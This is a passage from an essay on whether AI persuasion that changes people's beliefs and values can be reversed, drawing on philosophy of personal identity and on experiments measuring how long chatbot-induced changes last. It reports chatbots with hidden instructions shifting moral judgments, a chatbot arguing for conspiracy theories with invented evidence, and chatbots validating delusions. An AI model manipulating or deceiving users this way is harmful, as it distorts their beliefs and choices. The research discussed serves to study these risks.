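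The first premise is hard to deny for changes in values, given that Carroll and colleagues had trouble choosing between the original Bob and the changed one. It is weaker for beliefs about facts, because a developer can often check whether a claim is true before the chatbot makes it. The second premise is usually true, though the benefit can be small.

A made-up example shows how much being able to reverse a change can matter. Suppose a change has a 0.6 probability of being good, with a gain of 10, and a 0.4 probability of being bad, with a loss of 20. If it is irreversible, its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the person would be better off without it.

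Now let *q* be the probability that someone undoes a bad change, leaving a loss of 2 for the time and trouble. The expected loss from a bad change is then 2*q* + 20(1 − *q*), or 20 − 18*q*. With an expected gain of 6 and a 0.4 probability of a bad change, the expected value of the influence is 6 − 0.4(20 − 18*q*), or −2 + 7.2*q*. This is positive once *q* exceeds about 0.28, so the influence can be worthwhile even when reversal is far from certain.

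The example assumes that good changes last. If good and bad changes instead each fade with probability *q*, and a good change leaves no gain once it has faded, the expected value is −2 + 1.2*q*, which is negative for every *q*.

| Probability *q* | People undo only bad changes | Good and bad changes fade alike |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| 0.25 | −0.2 | −1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | −1.4 |
| 0.75 | 3.4 | −1.1 |
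| 1 | 5.2 | −0.8 |

This supports Pugh's view that control matters. Fading limits the damage from bad influence, but it also removes the benefit of good influence. Most of the value in the middle column comes from the person's ability to tell which changes to keep.

### Option value, and when waiting is better

Economists have a related argument about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered developments that permanently alter a natural site. If better information about the consequences is expected, the case for postponing the decision is stronger, because an undeveloped site can still be developed or preserved. Economists call the benefit of being able to decide after learning more "quasi-option value".

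The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that a government can preserve or clear for farming, without yet knowing how valuable the forest is. Preserving it will yield 320 if it turns out to be very valuable and 60 if it doesn't, while clearing it later will yield 140 either way. A government that commits to preservation now will get 320 or 60, while one that waits to learn the forest's value before choosing will get 320 or 140. Clearing the forest at once gives up that flexibility, and an analysis that only compares averages will miss the loss.

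An irreversible action can still be worth taking. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher as holding that irreversibility reduces an action's benefits, which the decision-maker then weighs against the costs in the usual way. By the same reasoning, an irreversible change of mind could be worthwhile if its expected gain were large enough.

Option value also gives a reason to wait instead of trying a reversible change. In the made-up example, a person who could find out in advance whether the change was good would accept only good changes. That would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, compared with 5.2 for trying the change with a guaranteed way back. The difference of 0.8 is the average loss from trying bad changes and undoing them. So if Martin can check the chatbot's claims about rents before he adopts its conclusion, he should, unless he would lose more by waiting.

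But people can learn some things only by trying them. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that arrives independently of a development from information that the development itself produces. Biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone clearing it, whereas an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil. In situations like the second, the case for some development is stronger, and it matters how little development is enough to get the information.

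If Paul is right about transformative experiences, changes of value are probably more like drilling for oil. Martin can read about life as a political activist, but he may have to spend some weekends at it to know whether he cares about it. This makes a small, reversible trial attractive, though it doesn't help if he never finds out whether the change was good. The OECD chapter makes a similar point about delay, which gains nothing if the ignorance is permanent. The changed Bob, who no longer wants to go back, may never learn whether his change was good.

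### Harm in the meantime and acts nobody can recall

The example favors the argument by assuming a loss of only 2 after reversal, since a bad change can do a lot of damage before anyone reverses it. If the loss after reversal is 10, *q* has to exceed 0.5 for the influence to be worthwhile. If the loss is more than 15, the influence isn't worthwhile even when reversal is certain.

Some of that damage comes from what people do while they hold the new view. *Who's in Charge?* used automated analysis to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted them, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, and acted on them. Such cases seem rare. The most common severe problem, severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one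 in a thousand conversations. But a user who regrets a message to a former partner has already returned to their old outlook, and this doesn't change the fact that the partner has read the message.

Pugh mentions that nobody can undo having had a treatment, but sets this aside because it is true of every medical procedure. It is harder to set aside in politics, because Martin may have voted, given money or ended a friendship. According to the study of Claude conversations, the effects can also compound, since people who act on distorted beliefs may end up in situations that reflect those beliefs more than what they care about.

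Reversing a change can itself do damage. In one set of tests, Waghmare and Sufi had an AI agent edit a file, made a later edit on another person's behalf, and then tried to remove the agent's change. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the other person's work every time. A more selective method kept that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but when they were on the same line, it made no change and left the conflict unresolved. A change of mind can be just as hard to separate from what follows it. After a year of supporting rent control, Martin may have learned about planning law and made friends in a tenants' group. He might want to give up the opinion but keep the knowledge and friendships, and this will be harder the longer he has held it.

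These are reasons to look at how soon reversal happens as well as whether it is possible, and to treat influence on a person about to vote or sign a contract as less reversible than the same influence on someone with no decision to make.

### Commitments that need a closed door

Some good changes depend on making it hard to go back. A promise is useful to other people because the person who made it can't drop it whenever they like. A recovering alcoholic may give away every bottle in the house and ask friends not to offer a drink. Alice similarly asked her AI assistant to refuse her later requests for junk food. The assistant would be less useful to her if it had to keep her old habit easy to resume.

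The calculation can include this drawback. Suppose that keeping the way back open halves the gain from a good change, from 10 to 5, because the person never fully commits to it. The expected value becomes −5 + 7.2*q*, which is now positive only if *q* exceeds about 0.69. Reversibility is still worth having if it works well, but not if it is fairly unreliable.

It seems sensible to distinguish restricting one's own future choices from having an AI system restrict them. An alcoholic who chooses to make drinking harder can still reconsider whether that was wise. A companion app that talked a lonely user into cutting off critical friends would also make it harder to go back, but that restriction would not be the user's own commitment device. The distinction is less clear when the user asks for the restriction after months of encouragement from the app.

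### "You can always undo it"

Companies could also use reversibility as an excuse. A developer who would hesitate to change people's politics permanently may feel free to try if the product has a reset button. The developer benefits from the influence straight away, while the users have to notice the change, object to it and reverse it.

The *q* in the example is the probability that someone undoes a bad change, which may be much lower than the probability that they could. Suppose half of the people with a bad change notice it, 70% of those try to reverse it, and 80% of those succeed. Then *q* is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28, which is the break-even point, even though the method works for most people who try it. A person who never realises that a chatbot changed their mind won't look for a way to undo the change, just as someone may never opt out of a nudge.

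Overestimating *q* can make a harmful product look beneficial. If a developer believes *q* is 0.5, the influence seems to be worth 1.6 per person, but if *q* is actually 0.2, each person loses 0.56 on average. The total harm grows if the mistaken estimate leads the developer to influence more people.

Experts make this kind of mistake too. Four years after Pugh's article, the medical review *Deep brain stimulation, lesioning, focused ultrasound* still called stimulation "a reversible process" without mentioning the evidence of lasting effects. In software, Waghmare and Sufi found that reopening a closed browser tab restored the unsaved text from a simple form in two browsers but not in a third. They conclude that an undo command alone doesn't justify letting an AI agent act on its own.

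Even an accurate *q* wouldn't be enough to judge whether the influence was acceptable, because the calculation covers only expected gains and losses. Reversibility makes an honest mistake less serious, but it doesn't justify deception. If a chatbot lied to Martin to win him over, the company would have wronged him even if he returned to his old opinion within a week.

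## Who decides whether to go back

Martin can return to his old view of rent control only if he wants to, and a month of evenings with the chatbot may have removed that wish along with the view. He may therefore never go back, even if nothing else prevents him.

This changed-judge objection is the main argument against relying on reversibility. Being able to reverse a bad change protects people only while they still think it is bad, and successful influence on values alters what they think is bad. In the earlier calculation, *q* was the probability that someone undoes a bad change. It is high when a clumsy campaign leaves people annoyed and ready to undo the change, but it falls as the influence gets stronger, because effective influence leaves them content.

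In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) gives the example of someone with close friends and rewarding volunteer work who firmly doesn't want to adopt a child. The government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail until the person gives in and adopts. Over the following months, the new parent comes to love the child and, on learning what the government did, is glad of it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, hold that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". The government's nudges pass that test, but they hardly seem compatible with the parent's autonomy.

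Asking which preferences the person would prefer to have doesn't help much because, as Pettigrew points out, these higher-order preferences often change together with the ordinary ones. Before the adoption, the person wanted to remain someone who put friends first, but now they want to be someone who puts the child first. We would still have to decide whose view counts, this time about which preferences to have.

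The objection is weaker for beliefs about facts. If the chatbot misinformed Martin about rents in Berlin, he will probably drop the claim when he sees the real figures, because he still wants his beliefs to be true. But if he has come to care more about security for tenants than about the rights of owners, rent figures will not show him that he has made a mistake.

A reversibility condition needs a rule for who decides whether to go back. The rule could let the person's earlier self decide, let their later self decide, require both to agree, or let the person decide after a period without the influence.

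### The earlier self decides

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, who will inherit large estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants but knows his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse even if he later asks, and to regard the man who asks as "his corrupted later self", but in middle age he asks for her consent anyway.

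We readily accept such promises when something impairs the later self's judgment. A friend who has promised never to give a smoker cigarettes can ignore the smoker's begging, and Odysseus's crew could ignore his orders while the Sirens sang. The nobleman's case is harder because he is thinking clearly. Parfit suggests that his wife may still feel bound because she made her promise to the young man she married, who in a sense no longer exists. Nobody can release her from it, just as nobody can release us from a promise to a dead friend to help his children.

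This rule is attractive for AI because it removes a motive for manipulation. A company gains nothing by lowering its users' standards if it has to meet the standards they started with.

But most people think that anyone of sound mind can release others from a promise made to them. Parfit compares this to the case of a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to ignore any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. It is similarly unclear whether a contract can bind a later self, since a person may be able to commit only their present self. Pettigrew adds that if people always had to follow the plan they once thought best, they could never act on new preferences. He sees no reason to give "the dead hand of the past" that much control.

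Doctors face a real version of this problem when patients with dementia have left instructions about their care. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended following such instructions. He argued that autonomy lets people shape their whole lives, including their final years, by their own values. He rejected the view that we respect people's choices mainly because they know their own interests best. That view would give advance instructions little weight, since people are poor judges of circumstances they have never experienced.

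Dworkin tested this idea on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions that applies even if he later begs for one. If he begs while competent, doctors should give him the blood, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. If an accident has deranged him, they should withhold it, at least if he would recover and be appalled. Both cases involve the prospect of regret, and they differ because only the competent man can cancel his earlier decision. Dworkin accepted the harsh consequence that respect for autonomy could mean refusing treatment to a demented patient who pleads to live, though he allowed that we might have other reasons to treat the patient.

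The best-known case in this debate is Margo, whom Dworkin introduced in 1993. *Advance directives in dementia care* (Shelton and Geppert, 2024) describes her as a woman with advanced dementia who eats heartily and happily looks at the same magazines for hours. Years earlier, she had said that she wouldn't want her life extended in this condition. If she catches pneumonia, should doctors withhold antibiotics?

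In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors should sometimes disregard instructions to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she argues partly from psychology that people tend to overestimate how much illness will reduce their well-being, and that many adapt to a life they once dreaded. Patients may also have forgotten the values behind their instructions and come to care about other things.

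Dworkin and Dresser disagree about Margo, but neither offers much support for overruling Martin. Dworkin lets the earlier decision prevail only after a person has lost the general capacity to direct their life by their own values, and Martin still has it. Dresser doubts the earlier decision's authority even over some people who have lost that capacity. Letting the earlier decision prevail might suit a user whom a chatbot has drawn into a delusion. But we would need evidence of incapacity besides the change in the user's beliefs, because religious converts undergo such changes too without becoming incompetent.

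### The later self decides

The law generally favours the later self. As Meier and D'Sa note, an earlier decision doesn't bind a patient who can still decide. The later self has usually also learned something, and this rule lets them act on it. Someone who has lived abroad for five years knows more about the life they chose than they did when they left.

But it also rewards whoever changed them. The government in Pettigrew's example gets the adoption it wanted and the parent's thanks. A company that could defend its product by pointing to satisfied users would have a reason to make users easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues found this same incentive with final reward.

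The rule is also vague about which later self counts. In another of Pettigrew's examples, someone at 1 pm wants to spend five minutes on social media but would rather skip it than spend thirty. They know how their preferences will change if they log on. By 1:05 they want to stay for thirty minutes, and at 1:31, after logging off, they again think five would have been best. A company would therefore get their approval if it asked at 1:05 but not if it asked at 1:31.

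Whether the parent should keep the child and whether the government acted acceptably are separate decisions, and part of the trouble comes from treating them as one. The parent can have the final say on the first without their gratitude settling the second. Similarly, a regulator could let Martin keep his new opinion and still fine the company that tricked him into it. This is the most plausible version of the rule, but it does little for a user who is content with a companion app but has lost their friends because of it. The fine may deter the next company, but it doesn't change that user's situation.

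### Both selves must agree

Requiring both selves to agree seems fair, but the rule needs a default for when they disagree. Suppose the earlier Martin wants to undo the change and the later Martin wants to keep it. If keeping it requires both to agree, he goes back, so the earlier self has in effect decided. The later self decides if undoing it requires both. Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD has the same feature, with inaction as the default.

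The rule works best when someone can change the options. Meier and D'Sa describe Ruth, a fictional patient with Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer, who is competent to make decisions both with her brain stimulator on and with it off. When it is on, her mood is low and she is unwilling to have a difficult operation that might remove the cancer, but she feels more confident about the operation when it is off. Doctors could adjust the treatment plans until she chose the same one in both states. Similarly, Alice might accept one takeaway a week both when she is worried about her health and when she is hungry.

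That isn't always possible, and seeking agreement can reduce the options. Meier and D'Sa warn against leaving a patient to consent to what is really a single plan that someone else drew up.

Compromise is a looser form of agreement. Pettigrew favours treating a person's successive selves as a group and choosing by a weighted average of their scores. Suppose the person in the adoption example now scores life with a child at 20 and life without one at 60. If they adopt, they will score life with the child at 90, and if they don't, they will still score life without one at 60. If the present self has weight *w* and the future self has weight 1 − *w*, adopting scores 20*w* + 90(1 − *w*), or 90 − 70*w*. Not adopting scores 60, so adopting scores higher only if *w* is below about 0.43.

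The result depends on the weight *w*, and Pettigrew leaves open how to set it. An influencer can also change the result. If heavier pressure produced a parent who scored life with the child at 160, averaging would favor adoption for any *w* below about 0.71. If scores from different selves share a scale, averaging makes manipulation harder than letting the later self decide alone, but stronger influence can still change the outcome.

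### The person decides after a break

Sometimes a person's judgment clears once they get away from whatever was affecting it, as the social media user's does at 1:31. If a rule removes only that pressure and lets the person decide once their judgment has cleared, it doesn't have to favour the earlier self or the later one.

Meier and D'Sa propose asking patients with brain stimulators about any later treatment twice, once with the device on and once with it off. Doctors would wait between the two for the effects of the current to wear off, which can take up to a few hours. If the answers match, the doctors can go ahead, but if they differ, someone has to choose between them.

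Doctors could follow the answer from the patient's usual state, because the patient will probably live with the result in that state. But if doctors later have to change the settings, other preferences may become more prominent. The patient has had the most time to think before giving the latest answer, though it may come from a brief and unusual state. The patient has had the least time before giving the earliest answer, and doctors would need new law to follow it over a later competent one. Meier and D'Sa think the most detailed picture would come from writing down the patient's reasons word for word in one state and discussing them with the patient in the other.

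Even this doesn't make the patient a neutral judge. Their stimulator is always either on or off, they remember the other state, and they often can't separate the effects of the current from their own reasoning. The "off" state isn't always the more authentic one, either. Another fictional patient, Margaret, has epilepsy and can make complex decisions only when her stimulator is controlling her seizures. Over time, an implant may also become part of who someone is. Meier and D'Sa don't rank their strategies, because that would mean taking sides on what an authentic self is.

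The parallel with AI fails because the effects of persuasion can't be switched off. Martin would keep the same convictions during a month without the app. Meier and D'Sa acknowledge that their check would be impracticable after electroconvulsive therapy, because its effects outlast the treatment. The check would be impracticable after persuasion for the same reason.

A break can still reveal influence that depends on constant contact. Someone who prefers a companion app to their friends while it sends affectionate messages every night may feel differently after two weeks without it. If they don't, it is unclear whether the preference is their own or a lasting effect of the app. People may also refuse to take a break. Meier and D'Sa would let doctors recommend switching off but never insist on it with a competent patient. If AI companies followed the same principle, the users most attached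 to a chatbot would probably be the least likely to accept a break.

### Preferring the old view because it came first

Suspicion of the changed self can lead us to trust the original self too much. Martin may also have picked up his old opinion of rent control from his parents or a newspaper, and never examined it.

Psychologists have found that people often favour whatever they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. In each group, about 60% preferred their own combination of price and reliability, and fewer than 6% preferred the other group's.

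Bostrom and Ord devised a check for this bias while defending the genetic enhancement of intelligence. When people think that changing some quantity in one direction would be bad, we ask them about changing it in the other. If they think that would be bad too, they should explain why the present level is better than nearby levels. Without an explanation, we should suspect bias, because a quantity that could take many values is unlikely to be at its best level by luck.

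Suppose Martin's support for rent control was 30 out of 100 and the chatbot raised it to 60. Someone who wants to restore the 30 because his new opinion is worse should say whether a fall to 10 would also have been worse and, if so, why 30 is better than both. One possible answer is that he reached that opinion after twenty years of renting flats, some with controlled rents and some without. The disruption of changing his opinion also matters, but by now it may favour staying at 60, if going back would mean losing friends.

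A second version, the double reversal test, adds an outside force. In one example, night shifts are wearing down a mother's patience, and an AI coach teaches her enough patience to make up the loss. Most people would approve. Later she moves to day shifts and becomes more patient than ever. If nobody would then want the coach to undo its teaching, there was no special reason to preserve her original level of patience, and the teaching would probably have had good results even without the night shifts.

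The test covers only consequences. Bostrom and Ord set aside objections to how a change comes about, so the test doesn't count against the view that the company had no right to move Martin's opinion in either direction. They also admit that it is less decisive for large changes, such as a religious conversion. Clarke (2016) argues that it applies in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believed, and that they overlooked a way for defenders of the status quo to answer it. The test is also harder to apply to values, because many of them don't lie on a single scale from less to more.

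A simpler check is to swap the order of the two views. Suppose Parfit's nobleman had been hard-hearted as a young man, had made his wife promise never to let him give land to the peasants, and had grown compassionate in middle age. Fewer readers would want her to keep that promise. Anyone who sides with the young man in the first story and the older man in the second is judging by the content of the ideals, and a rule based only on which self came first can't give both answers.

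### Writing one's values down in advance

The earlier self can't take part in any of these decisions once it is gone, so an obvious remedy is to keep a record. Before using the chatbot, Martin could write down what he thinks about housing, why, and how sure he is. He could also include two kinds of preference that Franklin and colleagues distinguish from ordinary ones. Meta-preferences are about which preferences he wants to have, and preference-change preferences are about how he is willing to acquire them. For example, he might write that he would be happy to become more sympathetic to tenants, but only through arguments he could check, not through flattery.

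Such a record would let Martin compare his old and new outlooks without relying on memory, and give him his old reasons in his own words. But comparing the record with a new survey can't show that the chatbot caused the difference, since he might have changed his mind anyway. It also can't show which outlook is better.

The record may not settle what the earlier Martin would have wanted. Dworkin gave authority only to actual decisions about the circumstances that later arose, and did not let others infer a decision from a person's general character. By that standard, "I care about fairness" is not a decision about rent control. Franklin and colleagues point out that the wording of a question can influence the preferences people state, and that people settle conflicts between their preferences differently in different circumstances. The record might also preserve the influence it was supposed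 to guard against if Martin wrote it after months of chatbot use or with the chatbot's help.

For these reasons, it is better to use the record to prompt Martin to reconsider than to let it decide whether he goes back. A company could agree to show it to him when his answers had moved far from it, pause the conversations about housing, and leave the decision to him. Martin might find his old reasons naive. But his earlier preferences about methods of persuasion would still be useful. Even if he was pleased with the result, an auditor could compare those preferences with the transcripts to see whether the chatbot had used arguments he could check or the flattery he had ruled out.

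## Whether changes caused by AI last, fade or can be undone

Martin's record would show how far his views on housing had moved, but not whether they would drift back on their own or whether anyone could bring them back. Experimenters test whether views drift back by measuring them before a conversation with an AI system, right after it, and again days or months later. Persistence is how much of the change remains at the last measurement, with no further influence in between. Experimenters test whether a change can be undone by trying to correct it and then measuring again.

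Most of this evidence comes from people who had a single conversation or session with a chatbot. The evidence on whole groups comes largely from simulations in which language models play the people.

### Political opinions over months

The longest of these follow-ups comes from the experiments that compared AI systems with debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 rated their attitudes a second time, half of them ten months or more after the conversation. The AI systems' effect had fallen to 1.9 points (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3), about a seventh of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI persuasion kept at least as large a share of its strength as human persuasion did. In a separate experiment on giving to charity, neither the AI systems nor professional canvassers had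 a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

Two measurements don't show how the AI effect changed between them. If it shrank at a constant rate over ten months, it halved about every three and a half months, and 92% of it remained after two weeks. The effect on opinions may well fade faster than that at first. But even if an experimenter finds no fading after two weeks, the change could still mostly disappear within a year.

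*Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, has measurements from the months in between. Participants discussed free trade or legal kidney markets with a chatbot that argued from consequences, moral rules, emotion or a story. Most of the changes were still present after a week. At seven weeks only the stories still had an effect, yet at eighteen weeks there was still a change when all the arguments were analysed together. This odd pattern may only mean that the separate groups were too small to reveal modest effects.

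The thesis also found that people who vividly remembered talking with the AI had changed more, while remembering the argument accurately made no difference. This could make an opinion harder to reconsider, because someone who remembers that a chatbot convinced them, but not how, has no particular claim to check.

### A moral judgment that lasted two weeks

The best-known evidence that chatbots can change moral judgments for longer than a day is *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by Teng and colleagues. They asked 53 people, mostly students in their early twenties in Hong Kong, to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. The acts included a manager promoting a relative despite her poor work and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. Participants rated each act, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and rated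 the act again.

For four of the acts, the chatbot had hidden instructions to change the person's judgment. If the first rating was above 5 it argued for leniency, and if the rating was below 5 it argued for a stricter view. For the other four, a second chatbot made conversation about neutral subjects, such as whether the person preferred dogs or cats. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight acts once more. The main comparison covers the 26 of them whom the chatbot had pushed in both directions, on different acts:

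| What the chatbot did | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Talked about something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Teng and colleagues write that the effects persisted. The data don't support their further claim that the effects strengthened, because the last two columns don't differ significantly in any row. Twenty-six people is also a small sample for estimating how long an effect lasts. On the study's overall measure, the chatbot's smaller effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved had disappeared after two weeks.

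A further problem is that the rule for choosing the chatbot's direction made it push ratings towards the middle, where chance would also have moved them. An unusually high or low rating is partly due to chance, such as a passing mood, so the same person's next rating tends to fall nearer the middle, an effect called regression to the mean.

To separate the two, Teng and colleagues looked at acts that people had first rated above 5 and then not discussed with the persuasive chatbot. These ratings held steady through the neutral conversation, which is good evidence that the persuasion had an immediate effect. But they fell over the next two weeks, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted. However, the chatbot's influence is the difference between these two sets of ratings, and that difference shrank, at least where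 the chatbot argued for leniency. It is unclear how much was left.

### A value shift that faded within minutes

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai found a shift that faded much sooner. They asked 200 US adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner liked the current one. Each participant wrote advice on three dilemmas and completed a values questionnaire after each.

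Before advising on the second dilemma, three-quarters of the participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the models to help people think and not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The rest read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Compared with these readers, people who had talked with a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point questionnaire scale. Most of the shift came from values such as personal success. After the third dilemma, which took about six minutes and which nobody discussed with an AI, the differences were between −0.06 and 0.08.

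A shift this short-lived can still affect a decision. The participants wrote their advice while the shift was strongest, and they reused words and ideas from their own chatbot's messages.

Rahman and colleagues explain the fading by distinguishing a person's general ranking of values, which usually changes over years, from the values they are thinking about most when they make a particular decision. On this account, the conversation drew people's attention to personal success, and the next dilemma drew it to something else.

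### Why one change lasted longer than the other

One possible explanation is that Teng and colleagues' chatbot argued for a particular answer, while Rahman and colleagues' chatbots were told not to. Another is that a judgment about one act is easier to change permanently than a general order of priorities, which many other experiences reinforce.

Two other experiments suggest that general attitudes don't always return to their earlier level. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single 30-minute exercise, designed to make people value helping others, still had a detectable effect four weeks later. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a 400-person experiment on intellectual humility, a general readiness to accept that one's views may be wrong. People who had a reflective dialogue with an AI became more humble than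 the comparison group, and the difference was the same size 14 days later. Changes to general attitudes can therefore last at least a few weeks when a conversation or exercise works on those attitudes directly. This makes the chatbot's aim the more likely explanation, though it isn't proven.

The experiments also differed in whether they repeated their questions. Teng and colleagues asked about the same eight acts each time, so participants could remember an argument about the teacher with the ruler or repeat their last answer. Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and new questionnaire items each time, which prevented this. Perhaps participants in the second experiment would still have given the same advice about the job in another city weeks later, even though their general priorities had recovered. To find out, experimenters would have to give the same chatbot either a persuasive or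 a neutral role, then later ask participants about both old and new dilemmas.

It is safer for regulators to assume that how long an effect lasts depends on the kind of influence, and has to be measured for each kind. A company could not then defend a chatbot that argues for moral positions by showing that the effects of a neutral one fade quickly.

### Correcting a false belief

Researchers first showed that chatbots could weaken beliefs that people had picked up elsewhere. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked participants to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and discuss it with a chatbot. The discussion lowered their belief by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later.

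Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested the method within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and again within days of the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. In both experiments, belief in the participant's conspiracy theory ended about 7 points lower with this method than after a discussion of something unrelated.

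The evidence is mixed on whether these conversations had a lasting effect on how people interpret later events. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth were about half as high among people who had the debunking conversation. In the follow-up to the Kirk experiment about a month later, 872 people answered questions about a shooting at a church. The earlier conversation had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about the shooting, though it left general conspiracy beliefs about 3 points lower. Both follow-ups measured beliefs other than the ones originally corrected, so they can't show how long those corrections lasted.

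Chatbots can raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each of whom chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, a chatbot without its usual safeguards argued either for or against the theory. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a hundred-point scale when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against.

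Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then went through a correction. They read that the AI might have used made-up information and confirmed that they understood this. Next they talked with a new chatbot, which could see the whole earlier conversation, including the hidden instructions. This chatbot rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In a second experiment with an ordinary version of the model, belief rose by 11.9 points and the correction lowered it by 15.4.

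One participant in that second experiment began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after the chatbot argued for the theory with invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction. The correction therefore left them much more sceptical than they had been at the start. That is a good outcome because the theory is false, but it means the correction was a second act of persuasion, and someone has to decide whether it was acceptable too.

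### Why ordinary corrections may work less well

Older experiments suggest that correcting false information may not fully undo its effects. In 1975, the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores. After the experimenters explained that the scores were invented, students given high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than students given low scores did. Psychologists call this belief perseverance. The students had probably already found explanations for their supposed success or failure, and kept believing them after the correction. A fuller debriefing that described this tendency removed most of the effect.

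In 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire, such as its thick smoke. They did so less when the reports gave another cause.

The correction for conspiracy theories had several of the features that helped in these older experiments. It warned people that the chatbot had probably misled them, answered the particular claims they had heard, and could offer other explanations, such as that aircraft trails are condensation. But Costello and colleagues asked only how strongly people believed the theory. Johnson and Seifert's readers could have said they didn't believe the false report and still reasoned from it. The first conversation had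 also raised belief in conspiracy theories it didn't discuss, and the researchers didn't measure those beliefs again after the correction.

It also helped that the correction came within minutes, before people had repeated the theory to friends or built other beliefs on it. There was no follow-up to see whether belief in the theory returned. For good ethical reasons, every misled participant received the correction, so there was no uncorrected group for comparison. Some people may also have given a lower rating because they had just learned they had been fooled.

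The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often people would undo such a change in ordinary life. The researchers told participants about the deception and brought them to the correction, but in ordinary life people would have to notice the change and try to reverse it themselves. Noticing may be the harder part. Participants rated the chatbot that argued for the conspiracy theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it, so they had no obvious reason to look for a second opinion.

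Rebutting false claims also works only if those claims persuaded the person. In the first experiment, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the quarter of conversations where the chatbot arguing for the theory was most accurate. A chatbot can mislead by choosing true facts and leaving out their context, and a list of errors wouldn't correct that. Rebuttal helps even less when someone's values have changed, as with Martin's concern for tenants, because a second chatbot could only argue for the other side.

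### Working without the assistant

Being able to stop using an AI system is of little use if the person can no longer manage without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials of whether using AI makes people worse at working without it, two with fraction problems and one with reading comprehension. One group had an AI assistant in a sidebar that would give answers on request, and the other worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups three more problems, which participants could skip without penalty.

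| Trial | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in the first trial is probably an overestimate. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with the assistant could pass that test by copying its answers. The rule therefore excluded 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had the assistant, which left a stronger comparison group. Liu and colleagues point out this flaw, and they fixed it in the second trial by testing everyone before the assistant was available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference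 in skipping was no longer significant.

How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second trial, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. The groups had done about equally well on the opening test, but people chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between the groups may explain the gap.

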